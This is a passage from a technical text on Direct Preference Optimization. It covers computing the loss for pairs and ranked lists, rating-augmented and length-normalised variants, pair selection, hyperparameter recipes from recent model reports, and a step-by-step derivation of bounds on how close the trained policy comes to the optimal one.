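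The remaining possibility is to have annotators compare two actions in the same state, as *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) does. If the votes follow a Bradley-Terry model on the actions' long-run values, a DPO-type loss recovers the optimal entropy-regularised policy even in a random environment, because those values already average over what might happen next. In the search example, annotators would split evenly between searching and answering, and the fit would be correct. The paper proves the recovery result for a tabular policy, with action pairs drawn uniformly. Its further argument for whole trajectories replaces the average value of the next state with the value of the state that actually occurred, so it holds only in deterministic environments. Comparing actions is also harder for annotators, because they have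 to judge how useful a search is likely to be before seeing what it returns.

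## Computing the loss on pairs and ranked lists

When the model writes the whole response, the DPO loss takes a few lines of code. For each comparison, it needs the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser under both the policy and the reference.

### One training step

The developer first builds the comparisons. The derivation assumes that the reference policy produces two responses to each prompt and a judge picks the better one. Both responses should include their end-of-sequence token, because otherwise the loss leaves out the probability of stopping there.

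The code then joins the prompt to one response and runs the model once over the whole text to get the log-probability of each token given those before it. It masks (discards) the values for the prompt tokens and adds up the rest.

```
function sum_logprob(model, x, y):
    logp = log-probability of each token of x + y, given those before it
    return sum of logp over the tokens of y

# once, before training
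for each pair (x, y_w, y_l):
    ref_w = sum_logprob(reference, x, y_w)
    ref_l = sum_logprob(reference, x, y_l)

# training
for each batch of pairs:
    pol_w = sum_logprob(policy, x, y_w)
    pol_l = sum_logprob(policy, x, y_l)
    u = beta * ((pol_w - ref_w) - (pol_l - ref_l))
    loss = mean of -log_sigmoid(u)
    update the policy to reduce the loss
```

Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −42 under the policy and −45 under the reference, so training has raised it by 3. The rejected response has −50 under the policy and −48 under the reference, so training has lowered it by 2. The log-ratios differ by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$ this gives $u = 0.5$, a loss of $-\log\sigma(0.5)$ = 0.474 and a gradient weight of 0.38. The policy is about 3,000 times as likely to produce the chosen response as the rejected one, but its implied win rate for the chosen response is only 62%.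 This is because the chosen response was already 20 times as likely under the reference, and the remaining log-probability difference of 5 is multiplied by $\beta$.

If training starts from the reference, the loss on every pair should start at log 2 (0.693), which is a useful check. A different value on the first batch means that the policy's and the reference's log-probabilities were computed differently, perhaps because dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) is active in only one of them. The check can't detect swapped winners and losers, because the loss is still log 2 when they are swapped.

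Masking the prompt doesn't change the loss if the code sums log-probabilities over tokens. The prompt comes first, so a given model assigns it the same log-probability whichever response follows, and its contribution cancels from the difference between responses. If the code averages over tokens instead, leaving the prompt unmasked makes the loss depend on the prompt's length.

The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities need to be computed only once. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes computing them for all pairs before the first update, so that no second model stays in memory. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory by about half. For 260,000 pairs, the stored values take up about 2 megabytes. The summed log-probabilities need single precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring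 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so rounding changes a log-probability of −347 by 1, which is large compared with the total difference of 5 in the example above.

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* truncates overlong texts from the right in its standard setup. In its setup for OLMo, a family of open models from Ai2, it keeps only pairs in which both texts fit within the length limit. Dropping pairs fits the derivation better, because a truncated response leaves the value of its last state in the sum, but it also removes the longest responses from the data.

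Developers often reuse public comparisons of responses that another model generated. That model can serve as the reference if it is available. Otherwise, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference, which brings the reference closer to the distribution that the data came from.

### Ranked lists

A judge who sees several responses can rank them all. The Plackett-Luce model describes such a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all $K$ responses, each with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the best of those left, and so on. The normaliser $Z(x)$ cancels from every choice, as it does for pairs, so implicit rewards can again replace the true ones. With $y_1$ for the top response and $y_K$ for the bottom one, the loss is

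$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}\right].$$

In the running example, the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. The judge puts C first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$ = 0.67 and then prefers B to A with probability 0.73, so the order C, B, A has probability 0.49. The loss on this order is 0.72 under the optimal policy. Under the reference policy, all six orders are equally likely, so the loss is log 6, or 1.79.

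The alternative is to split the ranking into the pairs C over B, C over A and B over A, and add up the three pairwise losses. The total under the optimal policy is 0.75. This treats the three results as independent, but independent results would be circular 13% of the time, with C beating B, B beating A and A beating C, or the reverse, which is impossible in a ranking. Each pair still has the right probability, because under the Plackett-Luce model any two responses follow the Bradley-Terry model. The true rewards therefore minimise the expected split loss too.

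Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the full likelihood and splitting lists into pairs are both consistent when the reward model is linear in known, fixed features. In feature directions that the compared responses cover, the estimation error of both methods shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number $n$ of ranked lists. They also proved that the full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that its estimates vary less once $n$ is large. Their finite-sample bound is nevertheless worse for the full likelihood, because it contains a factor of $K^4$ under the square root, where $K$ is the length of each list, and the bound for splitting does not. They attribute this to a loose analysis. In simulations with random three-dimensional features and up to 500 lists, the full likelihood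 had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater for lists of nine than for lists of four.

The advantage can be small for short lists. In the running example, the asymptotic variances imply that splitting needs about 5% more rankings to estimate the gap between C and A equally well, and less than 1% more for the gap between C and B. The theorem also covers only linear rewards, and a network's log-ratios aren't linear in its parameters, so the theorem suggests but doesn't guarantee the same advantage for DPO. Splitting makes a weaker assumption, because it needs the Bradley-Terry model to hold for each pair but doesn't need the Plackett-Luce model to describe how the judge ordered the whole list.

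For both pairs and ranked lists, the code needs to score each response only once per update. The implementation in the DPO paper takes a batch of scored responses and a list of which ones to compare. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had four completions for each of 25,000 film-review openings and made all six pairs from each set. Scoring each pair separately would have taken twelve passes per opening instead of four.

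### Adding numerical ratings

Developers build many preference datasets by having a judge model score each response in a pair and then recording only which one scored higher. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses the difference between the two scores, called the rating gap, in the loss.

Their main method, RDPO, adds the ratings to the reward in the regularised objective, with a weight of $\beta/\beta_1$. The parameter $\beta_1$ is small when the developer trusts the ratings. Repeating the derivation gives

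$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(u - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the rating gap. A pair with a large gap must reach a larger difference in implicit reward before its loss becomes small. In the worked pair $u$ was 0.5. With a rating gap of 2 and the paper's settings, $\beta = \beta_1 = 0.1$, the loss rises from 0.47 to 1.70 and the weight from 0.38 to 0.82. (Offset DPO, an earlier method that Lambert describes, also demands a margin that grows with the strength of the preference.)

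RDPO also changes the target. If the ratings equal the true rewards, RDPO with these settings counts every reward twice, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$ to 0.05. The theorem for RDPO therefore measures sub-optimality at $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$ rather than at $\beta$.

The other method, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as the true reward gap plus Gaussian noise of variance $V$, and maximises the joint likelihood of labels and ratings. Its loss is the DPO loss plus $(\Delta - u)^2/2V$. Because the two terms are separate, the method can also use pairs that have no ratings.

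For ordinary DPO with $N$ pairs, the paper quotes a bound on regularised sub-optimality of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\max}\,R^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class, $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails, and $C^{\max}$ a coverage coefficient for the worst-covered policy. For ML-RDPO, $R^2 + V$ replaces the exponential factor when it is smaller. The reason is that comparisons carry little information about large gaps. A response that trails by 5 wins 0.7% of the time and one that trails by 6 wins 0.2% of the time, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell the two gaps apart. One accurate rating does it at once.

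The proofs assume that both responses in a pair come independently from the same policy, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every bounded reward. ML-RDPO also needs the label and the rating to be independent given the two responses. That assumption fails in UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the experiments, where GPT-4's scores determine which response counts as chosen. RDPO doesn't need this assumption. With a particular $\beta_1$, which depends on the unknown error of the ratings, its bound is never worse in order than DPO's, however bad the ratings are.

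Viano and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured win rates against GPT-4 on two benchmarks. RDPO came first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the others. ML-RDPO came first in two. In a separate test on one model, ML-RDPO beat DPO even when half of the pairs had no rating. RDPO was robust to swapped scores on 30% of the pairs at $\beta_1 = 1/10$, but deteriorated quickly at $\beta_1 = 1/40$. Viano and colleagues tuned $\beta_1$ on one of the models and ran DPO at its usual $\beta$ of 0.1, so part of RDPO's lead may come from its weaker effective penalty.

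At the tuned value of $V$, 0.01, ML-RDPO is also close to plain regression on the ratings. For the worked pair with a rating gap of 2, the rating term is 112.5 and the DPO term is 0.47. Both methods use only the gap, so they treat two excellent answers the same as two poor ones if the scores differ by the same amount. Viano and colleagues leave the use of the individual ratings to future work.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

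The derivation calls for the sum of a response's token log-ratios. Many recent recipes divide this sum by the number of tokens. Ai2's report on its third generation of open models, *Olmo 3* (2025), uses this length-normalised loss, written here with implicit rewards:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right),$$

with $|y|$ for the length in tokens. If the chosen response in the worked pair has 60 tokens and the rejected one 40, their average log-ratios are 0.05 and −0.05, and $\beta = 5$ again gives $u = 0.5$.

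One argument for averaging is that a sum rewards length. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 4 to the summed log-ratio of a 400-token response and 1 to that of a 100-token response, but adds 0.01 to the average for both. If winners tend to be longer, as they often are, training with sums can reduce the loss by slightly favouring whatever is typical of long answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) adopts the averaged loss for this reason, citing earlier evidence that it performs better and reduces length bias.

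In a small test on 224 prompts, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a length-averaged variant of its method won 65% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the summed variant won 60%. The averaged variant also refitted a scale parameter, so the difference can't be attributed to averaging alone.

Averaging has a theoretical cost, because a perfect fit no longer gives the optimal policy. If the averaged log-ratios match the true rewards up to a shift $c(x)$ for each prompt, then

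$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{|y|\,(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}.$$

The length multiplies both the reward and the shift, so the shift no longer cancels out of the policy, and the probabilities of long responses move further from the reference than those of short ones. Suppose A and B have 100 tokens, C has 200, and $\beta$ is 100, which is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 1 for the shorter responses. The fitted policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.67, while the optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. If A is the long response instead, the fitted probabilities are 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59. A perfect fit therefore exaggerates the change in a long response's probability, whether that change is an increase or a decrease.

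### Training without a reference policy

SimPO, a popular variant, averages over tokens and also drops the reference. As Lambert gives it, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin that the winner must exceed. The score is now the average log-probability of a token, which is closer to what a model uses when it generates text. SimPO also needs no reference log-probabilities, though this saves little once a developer computes them in advance.

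The loss has no reference model, so it does not account for where training began. For the worked pair, with $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 1.2$, the loss at the start is 0.62 instead of log 2, because the starting model already gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability. In the derivation, dropping the reference from the summed loss is equivalent to using a uniform one, under which gibberish is as likely as fluent text. In the running example at $\beta = 1$, the fitted probabilities would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 whatever the starting model was. A real model trained this way stays fluent because it starts fluent and training ends early, since the objective has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. ORPO, another method without a reference, adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, which trains the model to keep that response likely.

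### Selecting the pairs

A developer with several scored responses per prompt has to decide which to compare. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples five responses, pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and keeps the pair only if the higher score is at least 4 and the lower is at most 3. The translation system in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) ranks eight candidates and uses four of the 28 possible pairs, with no candidate in more than one pair. Each pair has a margin proportional to the gap between its scores.

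Keeping only the top and bottom responses of each ranking gives clear contrasts but biases the fit. Suppose judges rank A, B and C according to the Plackett-Luce model. When the kept pair is A and C, C ranks higher 95% of the time, compared with 88% across all rankings. The best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are then 0, 1.19 and 3.00 instead of 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the policy answers C with probability 0.73 instead of 0.53, much as if the developer had chosen a smaller $\beta$. The policy's regularised sub-optimality is 0.09.

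Some recipes do not use a judge. For the reasoning models in *Olmo 3*, Ai2 took all the chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and all the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The idea, called delta learning, is that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. In Ai2's experiments, further supervised fine-tuning on the 32B model's responses made Ai2's model worse, but training on the same responses paired with bad ones improved it. Ai2 filtered only the chosen responses, since a faulty rejected response may still provide a useful contrast.

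The labels in such pairs never conflict, so the loss keeps pushing the two kinds of response apart until training stops. It also doesn't separate the differences between the models that matter from those that don't. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the 7B instruction model, whose data combine 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with whatever the user says, more than doubled during the DPO stage. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on the judged pairs alone. However, Ai2 reports that judged pairs at first brought no gains, even with a newer judge and newer models to generate responses, and helped only after it redesigned the pipeline to preserve a clear contrast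 between responses.

### Beta, learning rate and when to stop

By default, Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, used batches of 64 pairs and raised the learning rate gradually to 10⁻⁶ over 150 steps. For summarisation they raised $\beta$ to 0.5. Recent recipes differ from these defaults mainly in the learning rate and in whether they average the loss over tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, and *Olmo 3* both use the averaged loss. *GAW-PO* (2026), which weights tokens individually, and *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, keep $\beta$ at 0.1. All of them train for one epoch, or a single pass through the data.

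| Recipe | β | Learning rate | Pairs | Pairs per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning 7B | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 150,000 | 128 |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning 32B | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 200,000 | 128 |
| *Olmo 3*, instruction 7B | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 260,000 | 128 |
| *Limite 1B* | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 18,000 | 128 |
| *GAW-PO*, 7B | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 209,000 | 128 |
| *SHARD*, several sizes | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6,000 | varies |

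The two values of $\beta$ are on different scales. For two responses of 500 tokens each, averaging with $\beta = 5$ is the same as summing with $\beta = 0.01$. For two responses of 50 tokens, it is the same as summing with $\beta = 0.1$. The direction of the scale can also vary. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's DPO service with coefficients from 2 down to 0.05, but reports their reciprocals as $\beta$, so a larger value lets the model move further from the starting model.

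In theory, $\beta$ alone determines how far the policy moves, because it sets where the loss has its minimum, but training with these recipes probably stops well short of that minimum. With the averaged loss at $\beta = 5$ and two reasoning traces of 8,000 tokens, reaching $u = 1$ would require raising the log-probability of the chosen trace's tokens by an average of 0.1 and lowering that of the rejected trace's tokens by as much, which changes each trace's total by 800. A policy that far from the reference would be very different from one that a mild KL penalty would produce, so the learning rate and the number of updates have to limit the movement. This may be one reason the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* are trained with a learning rate about a twelfth of the instruction model's.

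The choice of optimiser has a similar effect. The usual choices, AdamW and RMSprop, divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the factor of $\beta$ in front of the gradient largely cancels. The learning rate then sets the size of each update, and $\beta$ mainly determines when a pair stops contributing much to it.

Developers choose these settings by comparing results. Ai2 tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and found that performance rose up to a point that depended on the task and then fell, which made early stopping important. *SHARD* gives the same reason for its small learning rate and single epoch. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched for DPO learning rates on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and selected 1 × 10⁻⁷ or 3 × 10⁻⁷, far below the 10⁻⁵ in *GAW-PO*. A setting copied from one recipe may therefore work badly in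 another. Trying several is practical, because one full training run of a 7B model on 209,000 pairs takes about 40 GPU-hours, according to *GAW-PO*.

### Where training pipelines use the loss

In open recipes of 2025 and 2026, DPO usually prepares a model for reinforcement learning. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* runs from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For the 7B instruction model, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 65.1% to 79.6% with DPO and then to 87.3% with reinforcement learning. Its score on AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat quality, rose from 21.8 to 43.3 and then fell to 40.9. One coding score fell from 20.0 to 18.8 with DPO, then rose to 29.5 with reinforcement learning. Ai2 also found that reinforcement learning produced larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

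*Limite 1B* likewise places DPO between distillation from a larger model and reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models for national use, describes training with no separate supervised stage. It uses DPO before reinforcement learning as a lightweight way to teach output formats and the model's identity. A further DPO stage trains on research tasks with tool use, in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. Which of two such transcripts is better can depend on whether a search happens to return something useful, so the bias against risky actions could arise in this stage.

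Lambert lists several other models trained with DPO in 2025, including Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Liquid AI's LFM2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, whose training combines DPO with a second offline loss. He thinks DPO works best in recipes that draw their training data from many teacher models, and that most large laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can reach higher peak performance. He also thinks the choice of DPO variant matters far less than the base model and the data.

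## From a small loss to a near-optimal policy

A developer can compute the loss on held-out comparisons, but not the distance to the optimal policy, because nobody knows the true rewards. The error in the policy's implicit rewards connects the loss to that distance. A policy with a low enough loss predicts win rates accurately, so its implicit reward differences are nearly right for the responses in the data. If the data represent the right responses, the policy is then nearly optimal. Each step has a short proof and loosens the final guarantee.

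Suppose that in the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, training produces a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. The optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

### The gap as a divergence

As the derivation of the loss showed, any policy's objective is $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$, so the gap is

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

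For the fitted policy, the contributions of A, B and C to the divergence are 0.084, 0.008 and −0.073, which add up to 0.019. Calculating the gap directly gives the same result. The policy has an expected reward of 1.20 and a divergence of 0.19 from the reference, so its objective is 1.008, which is 0.019 below the optimum of 1.027. The untrained reference policy has a gap of 0.33.

### From the loss to errors in reward differences

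Because judges disagree, even the optimal policy has a positive expected loss, such as 0.37 on A against C. The useful measure is therefore excess loss, the expected loss minus that of a policy that predicts every win rate correctly. Developers rarely know the excess loss, because estimating this minimum loss requires several independent judgements of the same pairs. A held-out loss of 0.60 could come from an excellent policy if judges often disagree, or from a poor one if they rarely do.

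For one pair of responses, let $d$ be the true reward difference and $\hat d$ the difference in implicit rewards. The expected loss on the pair is

$$\ell(\hat d) = -\sigma(d)\log\sigma(\hat d) - \sigma(-d)\log\sigma(-\hat d).$$

Its first derivative is $\sigma(\hat d) - \sigma(d)$, which is zero at $\hat d = d$, and its second derivative is $\sigma'(\hat d)$, the slope of the sigmoid. By Taylor's theorem, some point $v$ between $d$ and $\hat d$ satisfies

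$$\ell(\hat d) - \ell(d) = \tfrac12\,\sigma'(v)\,(\hat d - d)^2.$$

The implicit rewards of A, B and C under the fitted policy are −0.69, 0 and 0.81. The difference between C and A is 1.50 instead of 2, so the policy predicts that C beats A 82% of the time instead of 88%. The squared error is 0.246 and the excess loss is 0.0146. Dividing the excess loss by the squared error gives 0.059 for half the slope, which is its value at $v = 1.83$.

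To turn a small excess loss into a small squared error, one has to divide by the slope, and the sigmoid is almost flat far from zero. Since $\sigma'(v) = 1/(2 + e^v + e^{-v})$, which is at least $1/(4e^{|v|})$, any pair whose true and fitted differences both lie between $-R$ and $R$ satisfies

$$(\hat d - d)^2 \le 8e^R \times \text{excess loss}.$$

| $R$ | Win rate at a difference of $R$ | Smallest valid constant | $8e^R$ |
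|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 88% | 19 | 59 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 301 | 1,187 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 44,000 | 176,000 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 970 million | 3.9 billion |

The factor $e^R$ is the odds in the most one-sided comparison. If judges disagree at least 1% of the time on every pair, and the policy predicts at least that much disagreement, the constant is about 800. The same slope appears in most guarantees for preference learning. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) study rewards that are linear in known features. Their bound on the gap grows with the reciprocal of the slope at the largest possible reward. Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence on the reward range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

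It reflects how little comparisons reveal about large differences, which was also the reason for adding ratings. Fitting a difference of 1 when the truth is 0 adds 0.12 to the loss. Fitting 11 when the truth is 10 adds only 0.000017, so it takes tens of thousands of comparisons of that pair to notice the error. Often this error doesn't matter, since the optimal policy will hardly ever produce a response that trails by 10, and a fitted difference of 11 changes little. But it can matter when the data compare two good responses only with very bad ones, because both win almost every time and the comparisons reveal very little about which is better.

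The constant $8e^R$ also assumes the worst about the fitted differences. The slope at $v$ is tiny only if the true and fitted differences are both large and have the same sign. If the true difference is 0 and the policy's is 10, the excess loss is 4.3, which is easy to notice. The loss is convex, so once the error exceeds 1, the excess loss grows at least in proportion to it. For true differences of at most $R$ and any fitted difference whatever, this gives

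$$(\hat d - d)^2 \le 8e^{R+1}\,\max(1, |\hat d - d|) \times \text{excess loss}.$$

An overconfident policy therefore adds only a linear factor, while the exponential factor depends on the true rewards. Xie and colleagues prove a similar bound for their exploration method, which is exponential in the range of the true rewards and polynomial in the range of the policy's log-ratios.

The fitted differences still need some limit, but the DPO loss does not keep the log-ratios within a fixed range. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that a developer with a separate reward model can clip or normalise its scores.

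### From errors on the data to the gap

Let $g(y) = r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)$ be the error in a response's implicit reward. The fitted policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit rewards. Their normaliser is 1, so the objective with $\hat r$ in place of $r$ equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$ for any policy $\pi$. Restoring the true reward adds the average of $g$ under $\pi$. Applying this to both policies and subtracting gives

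$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

Xiong, Dong and colleagues prove this decomposition for any comparison policy. In the example, $g$ is 0.69 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.19 for C. Its average is 1.045 under the optimal policy and 1.008 under the fitted one. Subtracting the last term, 0.018, from the difference between these averages again gives a gap of 0.019. The errors are large, but much of each is a shift common to all three responses, which cancels when the averages are subtracted.

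The loss controls the errors only on responses in the data, while the decomposition averages them under two other policies. Suppose both responses in every pair come independently from a sampling policy $\mu$, often the reference. Let $\bar g$ be $g$ minus its average under $\mu$ for each prompt. The coverage coefficient $C$ is a number such that the mean of $\bar g^2$ under each of the optimal and fitted policies is at most $C$ times its mean under $\mu$. This holds if neither policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as $\mu$ does.

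The mean of $\bar g^2$ under $\mu$ is half the mean squared error in the difference between two sampled responses. An average is never larger than the root of the mean square, so dropping the helpful KL term leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{C\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\bar g^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{2C\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\hat d-d)^2\big]} \;\le\; 4\sqrt{C\,e^R\,\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the excess loss averaged over the pairs in the data.

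This bound is very loose in the example. With pairs sampled from the reference, the average excess loss is 0.0063. The optimal policy makes C 2.65 times as likely as the reference does, and the largest true difference is 2. These values give a bound of 1.40, about 74 times the actual gap and well above the gap of the untrained policy. Much of the looseness comes from treating the errors under the two policies as if they added up, when they nearly cancel.

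### From the number of comparisons to the excess loss

The argument so far applies to any policy with excess loss $\epsilon$, however the developer obtained it. The remaining step is to show that minimising the loss, which is maximum likelihood estimation, makes $\epsilon$ small when there are enough comparisons.

Suppose first that the policy class $\Pi$ is finite and contains the optimal policy. If the first response in a pair wins with probability $p$ and a policy predicts $q$, define the overlap as $\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$. The overlap is 1 if $p = q$ and smaller otherwise. Let $H^2$ be 1 minus the policy's average overlap.

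Now take the ratio of the likelihood of $n$ independent labels under this policy to their true likelihood. The expected square root of the ratio is $(1-H^2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nH^2}$. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its mean. Applying it to every policy in the class shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of them satisfy

$$\sqrt{\text{likelihood ratio}} \;\le\; \frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}\,e^{-nH^2}.$$

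The fitted policy has the highest likelihood in a class that contains the optimal policy, so the ratio of its likelihood to the optimal policy's is at least 1. Its $H^2$ is therefore at most $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

The excess loss is the KL divergence between the true and predicted win rates, averaged over pairs. If the true probability of a label is never more than $M$ times the predicted one, this divergence is at most $2(2+\log M)H^2$. (The reason is that $x\log x - x + 1$ never exceeds $(2+\log M)(\sqrt{x}-1)^2$ for $x$ up to $M$.) Differences of at most $R$ allow $M = 2e^R$, so

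$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{(2R+6)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The excess loss shrinks like $1/n$, which is faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ rate of many machine learning guarantees, because the class contains a policy that predicts every win rate correctly.

### The assembled bound

Substituting this into the bound on the gap gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}, \qquad K = C\,e^R\,(2R+6)\,\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

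To halve the bound, a developer needs four times as many comparisons. It depends on the following assumptions:

- Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each label is independent of the others.
- Both responses in a pair come independently from the same sampling policy.
- The policy class contains the optimal policy (realisability).
- No true or implicit reward difference exceeds $R$.
- The data cover the responses of both the optimal and the fitted policy, with coefficient $C$.
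- Training finds the policy in the class with the lowest loss on the data.

Real training runs usually violate the last assumption, because developers stop early and a network's loss is not convex in its parameters. The bound $4\sqrt{C e^R\epsilon}$ still holds for whatever excess loss the stopped policy has, but the developer has to estimate that excess loss from held-out data instead of deducing it from $n$.

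The size of the class is a bigger problem. The class of models with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 78 billion, so with 260,000 comparisons the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Theorists replace $|\Pi|$ with a covering number, which counts policies with nearly the same predictions as one. For a fine-tuned network, nobody knows how large the relevant number is. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

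### When the gap shrinks faster

The near-cancellation in the example happens for a general reason, which we can see by moving gradually from the fitted policy to the optimal one. Let $\pi_t$ be the optimal policy for the reward $\hat r + t g$, so that $\pi_0$ is the fitted policy and $\pi_1$ is the truly optimal one. Let $A(t)$ be $\beta$ times the log of the normaliser of $\pi_t$, which is also the optimal value for that reward. The first derivative of $A$ is the average of $g$ under $\pi_t$, and the second is the variance of $g$ under $\pi_t$, divided by $\beta$.

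The optimal policy's true objective is $A(1)$, and the fitted policy's is $A(0) + A'(0)$. Taylor's theorem then gives, for some $s$ between 0 and 1,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = A(1) - A(0) - A'(0) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(g).$$

So the gap is proportional to the square of the reward error. Half the variance of $g$ is 0.020 under the fitted policy and 0.017 under the optimal one. The gap, 0.019, lies between them. Zhao, Ye and colleagues proved a version with a constant twice as large. They were the first to obtain a $1/n$ rate for this objective from comparisons as well as from observed rewards.

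With a coverage coefficient $C$ that also applies to the policies in between, the earlier steps give

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2C e^R\epsilon}{\beta} \;\le\; \frac{2K}{\beta n}.$$

This bound is the square of the earlier bound, divided by $8\beta$, so it is smaller whenever the earlier bound is below $8\beta$. In the example it is 0.24 instead of 1.40, which is still far above 0.019 but below the untrained policy's gap.

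The same error in the fit can lead to a larger gap when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability, the first is better by 0.05, and the fit scores it as worse by 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal and fitted policies both stay close to an even split, and the gap is only 0.00125. With $\beta = 0.001$, the fitted policy almost always picks the worse response, and the gap is 0.05.

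A hundred times as much data typically makes errors ten times smaller, but the fit can still get the order wrong for a pair of responses whose rewards are ten times closer together. For such a pair, the gap with $\beta = 1$ falls by a factor of 100, to 0.0000125. With $\beta = 0.001$ it falls only by a factor of about ten, to 0.0049. A strong penalty makes the policy respond smoothly to its reward estimates, so small errors do very little harm. With a weak penalty, the policy nearly always picks whichever response looks better, so a small error can reverse the choice.

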